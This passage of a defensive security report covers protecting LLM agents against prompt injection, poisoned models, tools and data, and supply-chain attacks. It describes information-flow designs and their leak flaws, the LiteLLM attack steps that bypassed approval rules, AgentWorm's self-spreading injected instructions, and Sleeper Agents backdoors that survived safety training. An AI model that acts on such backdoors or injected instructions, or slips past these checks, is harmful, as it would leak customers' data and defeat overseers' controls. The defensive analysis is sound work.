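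OpenAI offers a version of this idea in ChatGPT. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a setting that limits browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off several features, including agent mode and file downloads. The user loses live search results and most long research tasks. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page says data can still leave through connected apps, which administrators control on company accounts. It rates reading from a trusted app as less risky than writing to one, because a write may leave something where an outsider can see it. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex.

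The last simple measure is to have a person approve every send. This can catch a strange recipient, but a leak to a plausible address looks like ordinary work. People also stop reading the requests if the agent asks too often. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports about 48 approval requests when an ordinary agent worked through AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini. Checks based on where the data came from cut this to 32 with the same agent and to 19 with a better-designed one.

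### Labels that follow the data

Such checks are called information-flow control. An allow-list treats all email alike, whereas information-flow control also considers the origin of each email's contents. For the retail agent, it would work like this:

1. **Label the source.** Software around each tool labels everything the tool returns. One label lists who may read the item, and another records whether an outsider could have written it.
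2. **Combine the labels.** If the agent makes z from x and y, the permitted readers are S(z) = S(x) ∩ S(y), meaning only people who may read both. If either item is untrusted, so is z.
3. **Propose a call.** The model asks to send z to a set of recipients R.
4. **Check the call.** A program outside the model permits it only if R ⊆ S(z), so that every recipient is a permitted reader.
5. **Block or ask.** If the check fails, the program refuses the call or asks a person.

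This would have stopped the gift leak, in which the agent told a parcel's recipient where the buyer was moving. The summary of the buyer's session would have listed only the buyer as a reader, so the reply to the recipient would have failed the check. The program wouldn't have needed to detect an address or an attack.

For actions such as refunds, a second check can require that no untrusted text influenced the decision.

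Labels spread quickly because nobody can tell exactly which parts of the input a language model used. Once the agent has read one customer's email, the software must treat everything the agent writes afterwards as untrusted. The two best-known designs avoid this by keeping most of the data away from the model that plans the work.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) uses two models, as Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) explain in *The LLMbda Calculus*. The planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second model reads untrusted text and returns values, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter records the sources and permitted readers of every value and checks a policy that allows or denies each tool call.

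Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, plans one step at a time. Its software replaces untrusted tool results with variable names, so the planner can pass an email to another tool without reading it. If the planner opens the variable, the software treats the planner's later decisions as untrusted. The planner can instead have a second model answer a yes-or-no question about the email. A policy may accept the answer because one bit is too little to carry an instruction or a customer's address.

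An agent with memory must also store the labels with its notes, or it could later retrieve a private detail as ordinary text. *SPA* (2026) extends information-flow control across separate requests for this reason.

### How much work the agent loses

Costa and colleagues found no real attack successes once they enforced label rules, either with FIDES or with a plain agent. The cost in completed tasks was large. These figures are for GPT-4o when nobody was attacking:

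| AgentDojo tasks | Plain agent, no rules | Plain agent with label rules | FIDES with label rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% |

FIDES did worse on travel tasks because many of them use tools that the rules permit anyway, and because GPT-4o struggled with the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some of the lost banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are supposed to prevent.

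CaMeL also completed fewer tasks with its policies on. When Garby and colleagues reran it on banking tasks, it blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs, about half as many as with the policies off. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer's screen. The adapted design retains up to 57% of the performance of the larger commercial models.

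Kolluri and colleagues consider it unfair to compare protected agents with undefended ones, because an undefended agent gets credit for every action it takes, though in practice a company would make it ask for approval before many of them. They therefore counted only tasks finished without asking anyone. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks, FIDES 50.1%, and their own PRUDENTIA 59.1%. PRUDENTIA gives the planner the rules, so it can look for a permitted way to do the task. It can also ask a person to vouch for a document once, instead of approving each action based on it.

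This argument works well for a retailer whose staff already approve most actions, but less well for a support agent that answers customers at night, when no staff are there to approve a blocked reply.

Vouching for untrusted data is also risky. Garby and colleagues built an agent that can vouch for data itself, and it completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies on. Two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. The agent marked the false instructions as trusted and paid.

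*Language-Based Agent Control* reports the most demanding test. All four of its models resisted all 105 ordinary attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks without any rules, so those attacks could not show whether the rules worked. The researchers then changed the software so that subagents obeyed the attacker. With Claude Opus 4.8, 275 of 735 attacks succeeded without rules and none succeeded with them, but the rules also reduced the number of completed tasks from 557 to 312.

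Its advantage over CaMeL is less certain. The paper reports that the system completes about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with rules on, but Garby and colleagues, citing what seems to be an earlier version of the paper, report that it completed 8 of 21 tasks and CaMeL completed 7.

### If the planning model is poisoned

The forced-obedience test comes close to testing a poisoned model, but the main agent was uncompromised. FIDES, PRUDENTIA and CaMeL all assume an uncompromised planning model and uncompromised tools, and Kolluri and colleagues explicitly exclude poisoned tool descriptions. These systems' perfect scores therefore apply to hostile data and don't cover a planner backdoored by its supplier.

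For tools that send data, PRUDENTIA permits a call if the recipients are allowed to read the data or if the planner decided on the call without seeing untrusted text. The second condition lets a user deliberately share a private file. But if a date or a topic in the user's own request triggers a backdoor, the planner has seen no untrusted text, so the rule would let it send the file to anyone. A retailer that distrusts its model should always require that the recipients be allowed to read the data.

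Garby and colleagues prove a stronger result for their own system. If a plan never marks untrusted data as trusted, even a fully compromised model can do only what the tools' checks permit. The model can still cause harm within those limits, such as giving a customer the wrong refund, but it can't email a record to a stranger if the email tool's check forbids it. The proof assumes that the developer has labelled the sources correctly and put a check everywhere data can leave the system.

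Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, go further and treat the model itself as the attacker. The model must submit each action in a fixed format, which a program translates into logic. The program then tests whether

C = s ∧ j ∧ Φ

can be true, where s is the current state of the session, j the proposed action and Φ the set of safety rules. If the three contradict each other, the action doesn't run. One rule marks a session as soon as it reads confidential data, and another bars marked sessions from the public network.

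In a 12-round test, Kimi K2.5 tried to take a confidential file out of a company network. It read the file in round six, could not get back to the public network, and eventually stopped trying. In a separate test with money transfers, the guardrail was run with six models. With five of them, it stopped every attack and blocked no legitimate work. The sixth produced no valid runs. The logic check took 0.44 milliseconds on average.

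"Provably secure" is a strong name for this, because the proof covers only the rules that somebody has written. In these small tests, each attack broke an existing rule. Wu and colleagues call the tests illustrative and acknowledge that a missing rule leaves a gap. The network rule would also be far too restrictive for the retailer, because an agent that had looked up a customer's order could no longer email that customer.

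### If a tool or a label is poisoned

If a malicious tool description makes the model choose the wrong recipient, the reader check on the genuine email tool still blocks the message, as it would if the planner were poisoned.

Malicious code is worse because labels don't follow data inside the tool. If the agent properly gives the parcel tracker a tracking number, the tracker's publisher can do anything with it. The reader check still limits what the tracker receives. If the tracker runs on the retailer's machines, an allow-list can also limit where it connects, but neither measure controls what happens on the publisher's server. The tool may also misreport its results, for example by marking hostile text as trusted. The retailer should therefore assign the labels in its own software, as Costa and colleagues did with wrappers around each tool.

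*CONTINUITY* (2026) considers a compromised component that signs false records with its own valid key. A separate verifier checks the whole chain of records before any action takes effect, and the planning model's explanations cannot authorize an action.

The reader check fails when the labels are wrong. If an insider marks the customer table as public, or adds an outsider to the list of readers, the program will permit the leak every time. A careless colleague can cause the same failure by importing old support tickets into a help index whose contents all count as public. The best reason to keep simpler restrictions alongside the reader check, such as giving the agent no web tool or only a short list of permitted servers, is that only restrictions that ignore labels still work in these cases.

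Labels can also be wrong because of a programming error. Garby and colleagues found a case in CaMeL that works roughly like this. A program sets a public flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a customer's balance is low. CaMeL marks the flag as private only when it changes, so if the balance is high, the flag stays public even though its value reveals that the balance isn't low. A second flaw let an attacker learn one bit from each blocked attempt and retry until they had the whole secret. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents. Its design inherits the first flaw but avoids the second because it doesn't retry.

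FIDES also has a known gap of this kind, because it doesn't hide the order in which the agent calls its tools. If the agent contacts a debt collector only when a customer owes money, the contact itself reveals the debt.

### The retail agent's exits

Suppose the retail agent can read five kinds of data and send text in four ways: replies, emails, the parcel tracker and web searches. Without restrictions, it can send any kind of data through any channel, which gives 20 combinations. The retailer then removes web access and adds a reader rule that only the customer may receive that customer's data, except that the courier's tracker may receive the tracking number. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes policy-authorised exceptions like this as a standard part of information-flow control.

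| Source | Reply | Email | Parcel tracker | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's own records and notes | Open | Only to the customer | Only the tracking number | Closed by removing web access |
| Other customers' records and notes | Closed by reader rule | Closed by reader rule | Closed by reader rule | Closed by removing web access |
| Staff-only help articles | Closed by reader rule | Closed by reader rule | Closed by reader rule | Closed by removing web access |
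| Stored credentials | Closed by reader rule | Closed by reader rule | Closed by reader rule | Closed by removing web access |
| System prompt | Open | Open | Open | Closed by removing web access |

Removing web access closes five combinations, and the reader rule closes another nine. Two more are narrower, and four remain open. The system prompt has to be labelled public, because the agent reads it in every session and a private label would block every reply, so the retailer should keep secrets out of it. Canary tests can check that the closed combinations are in fact closed.

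The agent can no longer look up a manufacturer's manual or check whether a courier is on strike. It can't send an invoice to a customer's accountant or an order record to a repair firm. It can't tell a gift's recipient the delivery date unless the retailer adds the recipient as a reader of that field. It can't use a staff-only article when it writes to a customer, although a second model could read the article and return a yes or no on whether the item qualifies for a refund.

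The agent could still do some of this work if the customer consented. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) treats everyone except the customer as an outsider until the customer authorises a particular disclosure. The customer should give that consent on the retailer's website, because a poisoned agent could fabricate consent if it were the one recording it.

An agent can still leak data by combining permitted actions, a limitation that *SoK* (2026) notes for CaMeL. The retail agent is allowed to update a customer's email address and to email customers their own records. A poisoned agent could change the address to the attacker's and then send the record there, and each step would pass its check. To prevent this, the email tool should use the address on file when the session began, and the retailer should confirm any change through the old address before using the new one.

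## Approving changes, tracing poison and recovering

The reader labels, the list of permitted servers and the email tool's checks are settings, so anyone with permission to edit them, or a thief with that person's login, can undo them in a minute. The retailer therefore needs to control who changes the agent's parts and know how to clean up when that control fails.

### Insiders at ByteDance and xAI

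In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a research project's AI models. According to the BBC, ByteDance denied that the damage exceeded $10 million and said its commercial models were unaffected. In November Reuters, citing Chinese media, reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

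ByteDance did not publish a technical account, so outsiders can't tell whether the intern got around a review or never faced one. If the company's public statement is right, an intern had enough access to spoil a training run. ByteDance reported no loss of private data.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, gave more detail about two edits to Grok's system prompt. In February 2025 users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said on X that an employee had added it in the belief that it would help, and that xAI removed it once users pointed it out.

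On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and had bypassed its review process. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

By xAI's account, a review process existed in May, but the live system would still run a prompt that had skipped it. To close that gap, the program that loads the prompt has to reject any version without a recorded approval. The approval check also has to cover more than the prompt file. In July 2025, xAI blamed a series of extremist posts by Grok on an update to code upstream of the bot. The update was live for 16 hours, and xAI did not call it unauthorised.

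Users noticed the two unauthorised edits because they changed Grok's public answers. Neither edit leaked data. If an employee had instead told a support agent to copy customer records to an outside address, the public would have seen nothing odd.

### Two approvals from one attacker

The usual remedy is two-person approval, in which one employee proposes a change and the system applies it only after another approves. This should stop a lone insider and catch many honest mistakes. It fails if the two people collude, if the second approves without reading the change, or if one person controls both accounts.

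The last of these happened in October 2026 at LiteLLM, the router that attackers had already compromised in March. LiteLLM's *v1.83.0* describes the company's response to the first attack, which included a week without releases, an outside forensic review and a new release pipeline with short-lived credentials. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish a release.

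Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace how the attacker got past all this:

1. On 27 May LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file with the master key to an experimental platform for coding agents. Staff soon removed the file and identified the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked this one.
2. On 10 October, 136 days later, the attacker used the key to enter the platform. It held a GitHub access token so that its agents could propose code changes. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation and carried all of the owner's powers.
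3. The attacker ran automated jobs in LiteLLM's repositories to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker proposed a change that would make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. The approval rules blocked it, so the attacker switched them off with the owner's token.
5. On 21 October the attacker started a release with one token and approved it with another.

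The laptop rule would have hindered the fifth step, but LiteLLM had relaxed it that week so that any two engineers could release urgent fixes. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway. They think the attacker used separate accounts because that would look normal in the logs. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year, users urged to rotate credentials* (2026), the attacker used a third account to delete the records of the release jobs.

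LiteLLM's rule required two tokens, which doesn't guarantee two people. The retailer can make this gap harder to exploit by having the second person approve with a physical key on a separate device. Any temporary exception should expire automatically. An administrator can usually switch the rules off, so doing that should at least alert someone the administrator can't remove from the alert list.

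The second step deserves as much attention as the approvals. The agents needed only permission to propose code changes, but they could rewrite every repository. With a narrower token, the forgotten key would have given the attacker far less access.

### What a signature proves

A hash shows only that a file hasn't changed, while a digital signature also shows who vouched for it. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without the private key, an attacker can't produce a valid signature for an altered file.

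The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of a signing tool for AI models in April 2025. The tool hashes each of a model's files, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, so a single signature covers the weights, the settings and the chat template. Doctoring the template, as in the earlier experiments, would invalidate the original publisher's signature. The attacker could still sign the doctored model with another key, so the buyer has to check whose signature it is.

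SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a set of OpenSSF standards for recording how software was made. The build system writes a record, called provenance, that lists the source code it used, the process it ran and the hash of the result. At level 1 the record only has to exist. At level 2 a hosted build service signs it, and at level 3 that service also keeps the signing key out of reach of user-written build steps.

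According to LiteLLM's incident reports, the company's own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious October release.

| Check on 21 October | Result |
|---|---|
| Compare the file's hash with the one on PyPI | Match, because PyPI was serving the malicious file |
| Verify the signature on the container image | Valid |
| Read the source code under the official version label | Clean, because the malicious code was never there |
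| Read the source repository named in the image's build record | Berri-AI/litellm, when the real one is BerriAI/litellm |

Only the last check would have exposed the release, and only if someone had recorded the expected repository beforehand. A program that compares the two names would catch the one-hyphen difference that a person could easily overlook. The build record in SLSA is meant for this kind of comparison. A retailer that checked only whether a build record existed and had a valid signature would have installed the malware.

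LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October. Since 15 November it has used keyless signing, in which the build system gets a short-lived certificate for each release and stores no long-term key. This improves protection against key theft, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the October attack, because the attacker controlled the pipeline, which would still have received its certificate.

A signature also doesn't show that the signer was careful or honest. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that in July 2025 an attacker used a token with excessive permissions to add destructive instructions for the agent to an official release of Amazon's Q Developer extension. The instructions did no damage because they contained a syntax error, but a signature from Amazon on that release would have been genuine. Likewise, a signature can prove which vendor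 delivered a batch of 4,000 traces to the retailer, but a vendor who has poisoned 100 of them will sign the batch too.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists a product's components, with the version, supplier and ideally the hash of each. The two main formats for software, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for models and datasets. The retailer's list would name the base model, adapters, template, trace batches, index snapshot, tools and guardrail.

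The list shows which agents contain a bad part once someone has found it, but like source records for traces, it doesn't detect poison. It has to record what actually ran. menow.fr's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 compromis* points out that when a deployment file specifies the "latest" image, only the launch history and the image's exact identifier show which image started on a given day.

A list is also limited by what the supplier knows. If a model publisher enters "customer service conversations, 2025" as a dataset, the retailer cannot trace anything from that entry. Agents that load tools while they run need a new list for each session, or at least a log of what they loaded.

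### What guidance and law require

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI, with agencies from Britain, Australia and New Zealand, published guidance on securing the data behind AI systems. They recommend that organisations record where data came from in a signed, append-only ledger, verify data with hashes, and have whoever changes a dataset sign the new version. They also warn that an attacker can buy an expired web domain that a public dataset still links to and change the content. Checking the content against a hash recorded when the dataset was assembled would reveal the change.

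This is good advice for tracking changes, but it isn't binding. Neither is the taxonomy of attacks that [NIST](#) published in 2025, which describes poisoning, its countermeasures and their limits.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who try to alter their use or behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks on training data and pre-trained components, which the article calls data poisoning and model poisoning. Providers choose the measures, so the article does not specifically require signatures or a second approver.

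These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A shop's support agent probably isn't high-risk, although the same software would be if the shop used it to screen job applicants. Article 15 also refers to "unauthorised third parties", which fits an outside attacker much better than an employee with edit rights.

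The retailer's firmest legal duties after a leak come from data-protection law, which applies whether or not an AI system was involved. In the EU, a company must report many leaks of personal data to the regulator, and to do so properly it needs logs that show whose records leaked.

### The first hours after a compromise

The October release shows how fast a company has to act. These are the times in UTC:

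| Time on 21 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:39 | The malicious package appears on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Container images follow |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM notices |
| 13:23 | PyPI stops serving the package |
| 14:20 | The last container images are gone |
| By about 16:10 | The attacker is trying out stolen Amazon cloud credentials |

Martin cites the security company Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. If they came at an even rate, about 38,000 happened before LiteLLM noticed anything. The container images took longer to remove because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the image registry. The number of victims is unknown, as it is for skill installs. As of 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

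The last row matters most to users because the attacker was still using stolen keys almost three hours after the package was removed from PyPI. A user who only deleted the package remained exposed.

The malware was also awkward to remove because it ran whenever Python started, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. Reinstalling the package with pip, Python's installer, would have started the malware again, since pip runs on Python. According to IT-Administrator, LiteLLM told users to delete the malicious files without starting Python, stop the background process, preferably rebuild the environment with an older version, and then replace their credentials.

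The retailer can revoke the old credentials immediately from a clean computer and issue new ones only after the rebuild. Malware that is still running could steal new credentials issued earlier, while waiting to revoke the old ones would leave them usable, and the attacker needed less than five hours. The agent will be out of service until the new credentials are issued, but that is much less harmful than a leak.

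*Compositional Threat Analysis* sets out a recovery plan for poisoned agents that fits this well. Combined with the LiteLLM case, it gives the following order:

1. **Take away the agent's powers.** Revoke its credentials, block outbound connections, make shared storage read-only and stop agents from syncing with each other. Nobody needs to know where the poison is to do this.
2. **Save the evidence.** Copy the logs and record a hash of every part before anyone repairs anything. Keep the copies where the affected accounts can't reach them, since an attacker may delete records, as happened at LiteLLM.
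3. **Find out what ran.** Match exact file hashes and start times against the known bad versions. LiteLLM warned that the absence of the telltale files did not prove a computer was clean.
4. **Rebuild every part that could have changed.** Use copies from outside the affected system.
5. **Issue new credentials and test.** Run the canary tests before the agent gets its network access back, and then restore one exit at a time.
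6. **Tell the people downstream.** This includes customers whose data left and anyone who received a model, dataset or tool from the affected system.

LiteLLM's response followed much of this. It locked its registries, removed all but one trusted account from its GitHub organisation, and assumed that the attacker had every key. By 23 October it was revoking all of them, including those it had no evidence the attacker had reached. This made sense because the attack had begun with a single key that somebody had meant to revoke.

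For an agent, the fourth step covers more than the stolen passwords. The October malware also loaded tools for running further code, so the attacker could have edited a prompt, an index or a trace log on an affected computer. Nobody has reported such edits. The retailer can check for them by comparing each part with its approved hash, and should exclude any trace recorded on that computer from the next training set.

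### Where poison stays

*Compositional Threat Analysis* (August 2026), nicknamed "Order 66", argues that replacing the model removes only the poison in the model. The table organizes the paper's analysis by the parts of the retailer's agent and adds some examples of copies.

| Part | How long poison stays | What removes it | Copies that may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Through cleared conversations and often through more training | A clean model with a known hash | Fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions, offline copies |
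| Adapter (small add-on weights) | As long as the agent loads it | Going back to the clean base model without it | Models into which someone has merged it |
| Chat template | As long as the model package is in use | Reinstalling the template and the software that loads it | Repackaged model files |
| Retrieval index | Until someone removes the passages | Rebuilding from documents of known origin | Other indices, summaries, backups |
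| Memory | Until someone removes the records | Rebuilding from records of known origin | Summaries, synced profiles, other agents' memories |
| Prompt and instruction files | Across restarts | Restoring a signed copy that the agent can't edit | Other project folders, synced settings |
| Tools and skills | On every computer that installed them | Uninstalling, rebuilding the environment and replacing every credential within reach | Installed copies, startup commands left behind |

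Poison outside the weights is usually easier to remove, but it can return from a place that nobody cleaned. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites AgentWorm, an experiment in which a single message made an agent write the attacker's instructions into its startup file and pass them to other agents. The instructions survived five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this. Blocking the harmful command sometimes left an agent that did nothing harmful itself but could still infect others. If the retailer rebuilds one such agent and reconnects it to the others, they may reinfect it the same day.

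A sealed environment that kept the agent from changing its startup files stopped the full infection in every test, but none of the 82 public configurations the researchers could read had that protection turned on.

Tools have a similar problem, because installed copies remain after a registry deletes its own. Researchers confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, and the registries removed all of them, but users still had to uninstall their copies. Even uninstalling may not be enough. In May 2026, malware in about 323 npm packages added startup commands to Claude Code's settings and to a popular code editor. It then copied the commands into other projects on the same computer, so it could keep running after the user deleted the original package.

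Poison can also spread from one part of the system to another. Suppose someone adds a help article containing a false address on 3 March. The agent reads it and saves the address in several customers' memories. On 1 April the retailer fine-tunes a new model on March's successful traces, some of which send records to that address. On 10 May an employee finds the article and deletes it, but the memories still contain the address, and the new model may have learned it.

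The retailer therefore has to find both the bad item and the date it arrived. Everything made from the index after 3 March is suspect, including memories, traces, models and backups. An April backup would restore the false article, while a February one would be safe but lack two months of genuine changes. Rebuilding from individual records avoids this choice if each record has a date and an author.

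### Tracing the poison

The responsible part is hard to find because poisoned weights, a poisoned memory and a one-off injected instruction can all produce the same suspicious tool call. If the retailer has saved the exact session, it can replay that session in a sealed copy of the agent and swap the parts. There are two ways to do this, which are used to find out different things.

| Replay | If the leak occurs | If it doesn't |
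|---|---|---|
| The suspect agent with one part replaced by a clean copy | That part isn't needed for the leak | The leak depends on that part |
| A clean agent with one suspect part added | That part is enough by itself | It is harmless or needs another part |

Both tests are useful because a weak tendency in the model may do harm only when combined with a particular memory. In that case, replacing either part would stop the leak, but adding either one alone to a clean agent would not reproduce it. Model outputs also vary from run to run, so each replay needs repeating. This method is a reasonable inference from how the parts work, but no published study seems to have measured how well it performs.

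Once the retailer knows that the index is responsible, finding the bad passage is fairly easy. The log shows which passages the agent read, and rerunning the agent with one passage removed at a time will usually reveal the bad one. If several passages repeat the same false address, removing any one of them changes nothing, so the retailer should also run the agent with each passage alone.

Poison is much harder to trace in training data, since a model doesn't keep a list of the examples behind an action. *Poison Forensics* (Shan et al., 2022) starts from one known misbehaviour, groups the training examples, and repeatedly discards groups that were not responsible for it until only the suspected poison remains. More than 98% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found almost 97% of the poison. The method was tested on image and malware classifiers, so these figures may not carry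 over to agents' long traces. If the leaked data went to a distinctive address, searching the stored traces for that address would be a better start.

Evidence on cleaning up after poisoning is generally thin. Truong-Le and colleagues found 660 cases in which a source matched a safeguard to an attack, but only 278 (42%) came with a direct test. The safeguards they collected include memory clean-up, removal of poisoned documents and notices to downstream users.

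### When retraining works

If the retailer finds poisoned traces, it can't rely on further training with good data to repair the model, because backdoors mostly survived this in the earlier experiments. Training directly against the bad behaviour can be worse. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* study, in which researchers built models that wrote insecure code after a trigger, then trained them on inputs designed to bring out the bad behaviour. In some settings, the models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely and stopped reacting to inputs that only resembled it, so the backdoor survived and became harder to find.

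After an incident, the retailer may know the trigger, which an ordinary buyer would not. It could train the model to behave properly when that trigger appears. The model would then pass a test with the same trigger, but the test would not show whether a slightly different phrase still activates the backdoor, or whether the supplier planted a second one.

The dependable way to remove the poison is to go back to the base model, drop everything from the responsible supplier and repeat the fine-tuning. For 4,000 traces this is a modest job. It works only if the base model was clean and the retailer has identified the right supplier. The retailer must also have kept the base model, the individual traces and a record of who supplied each one.
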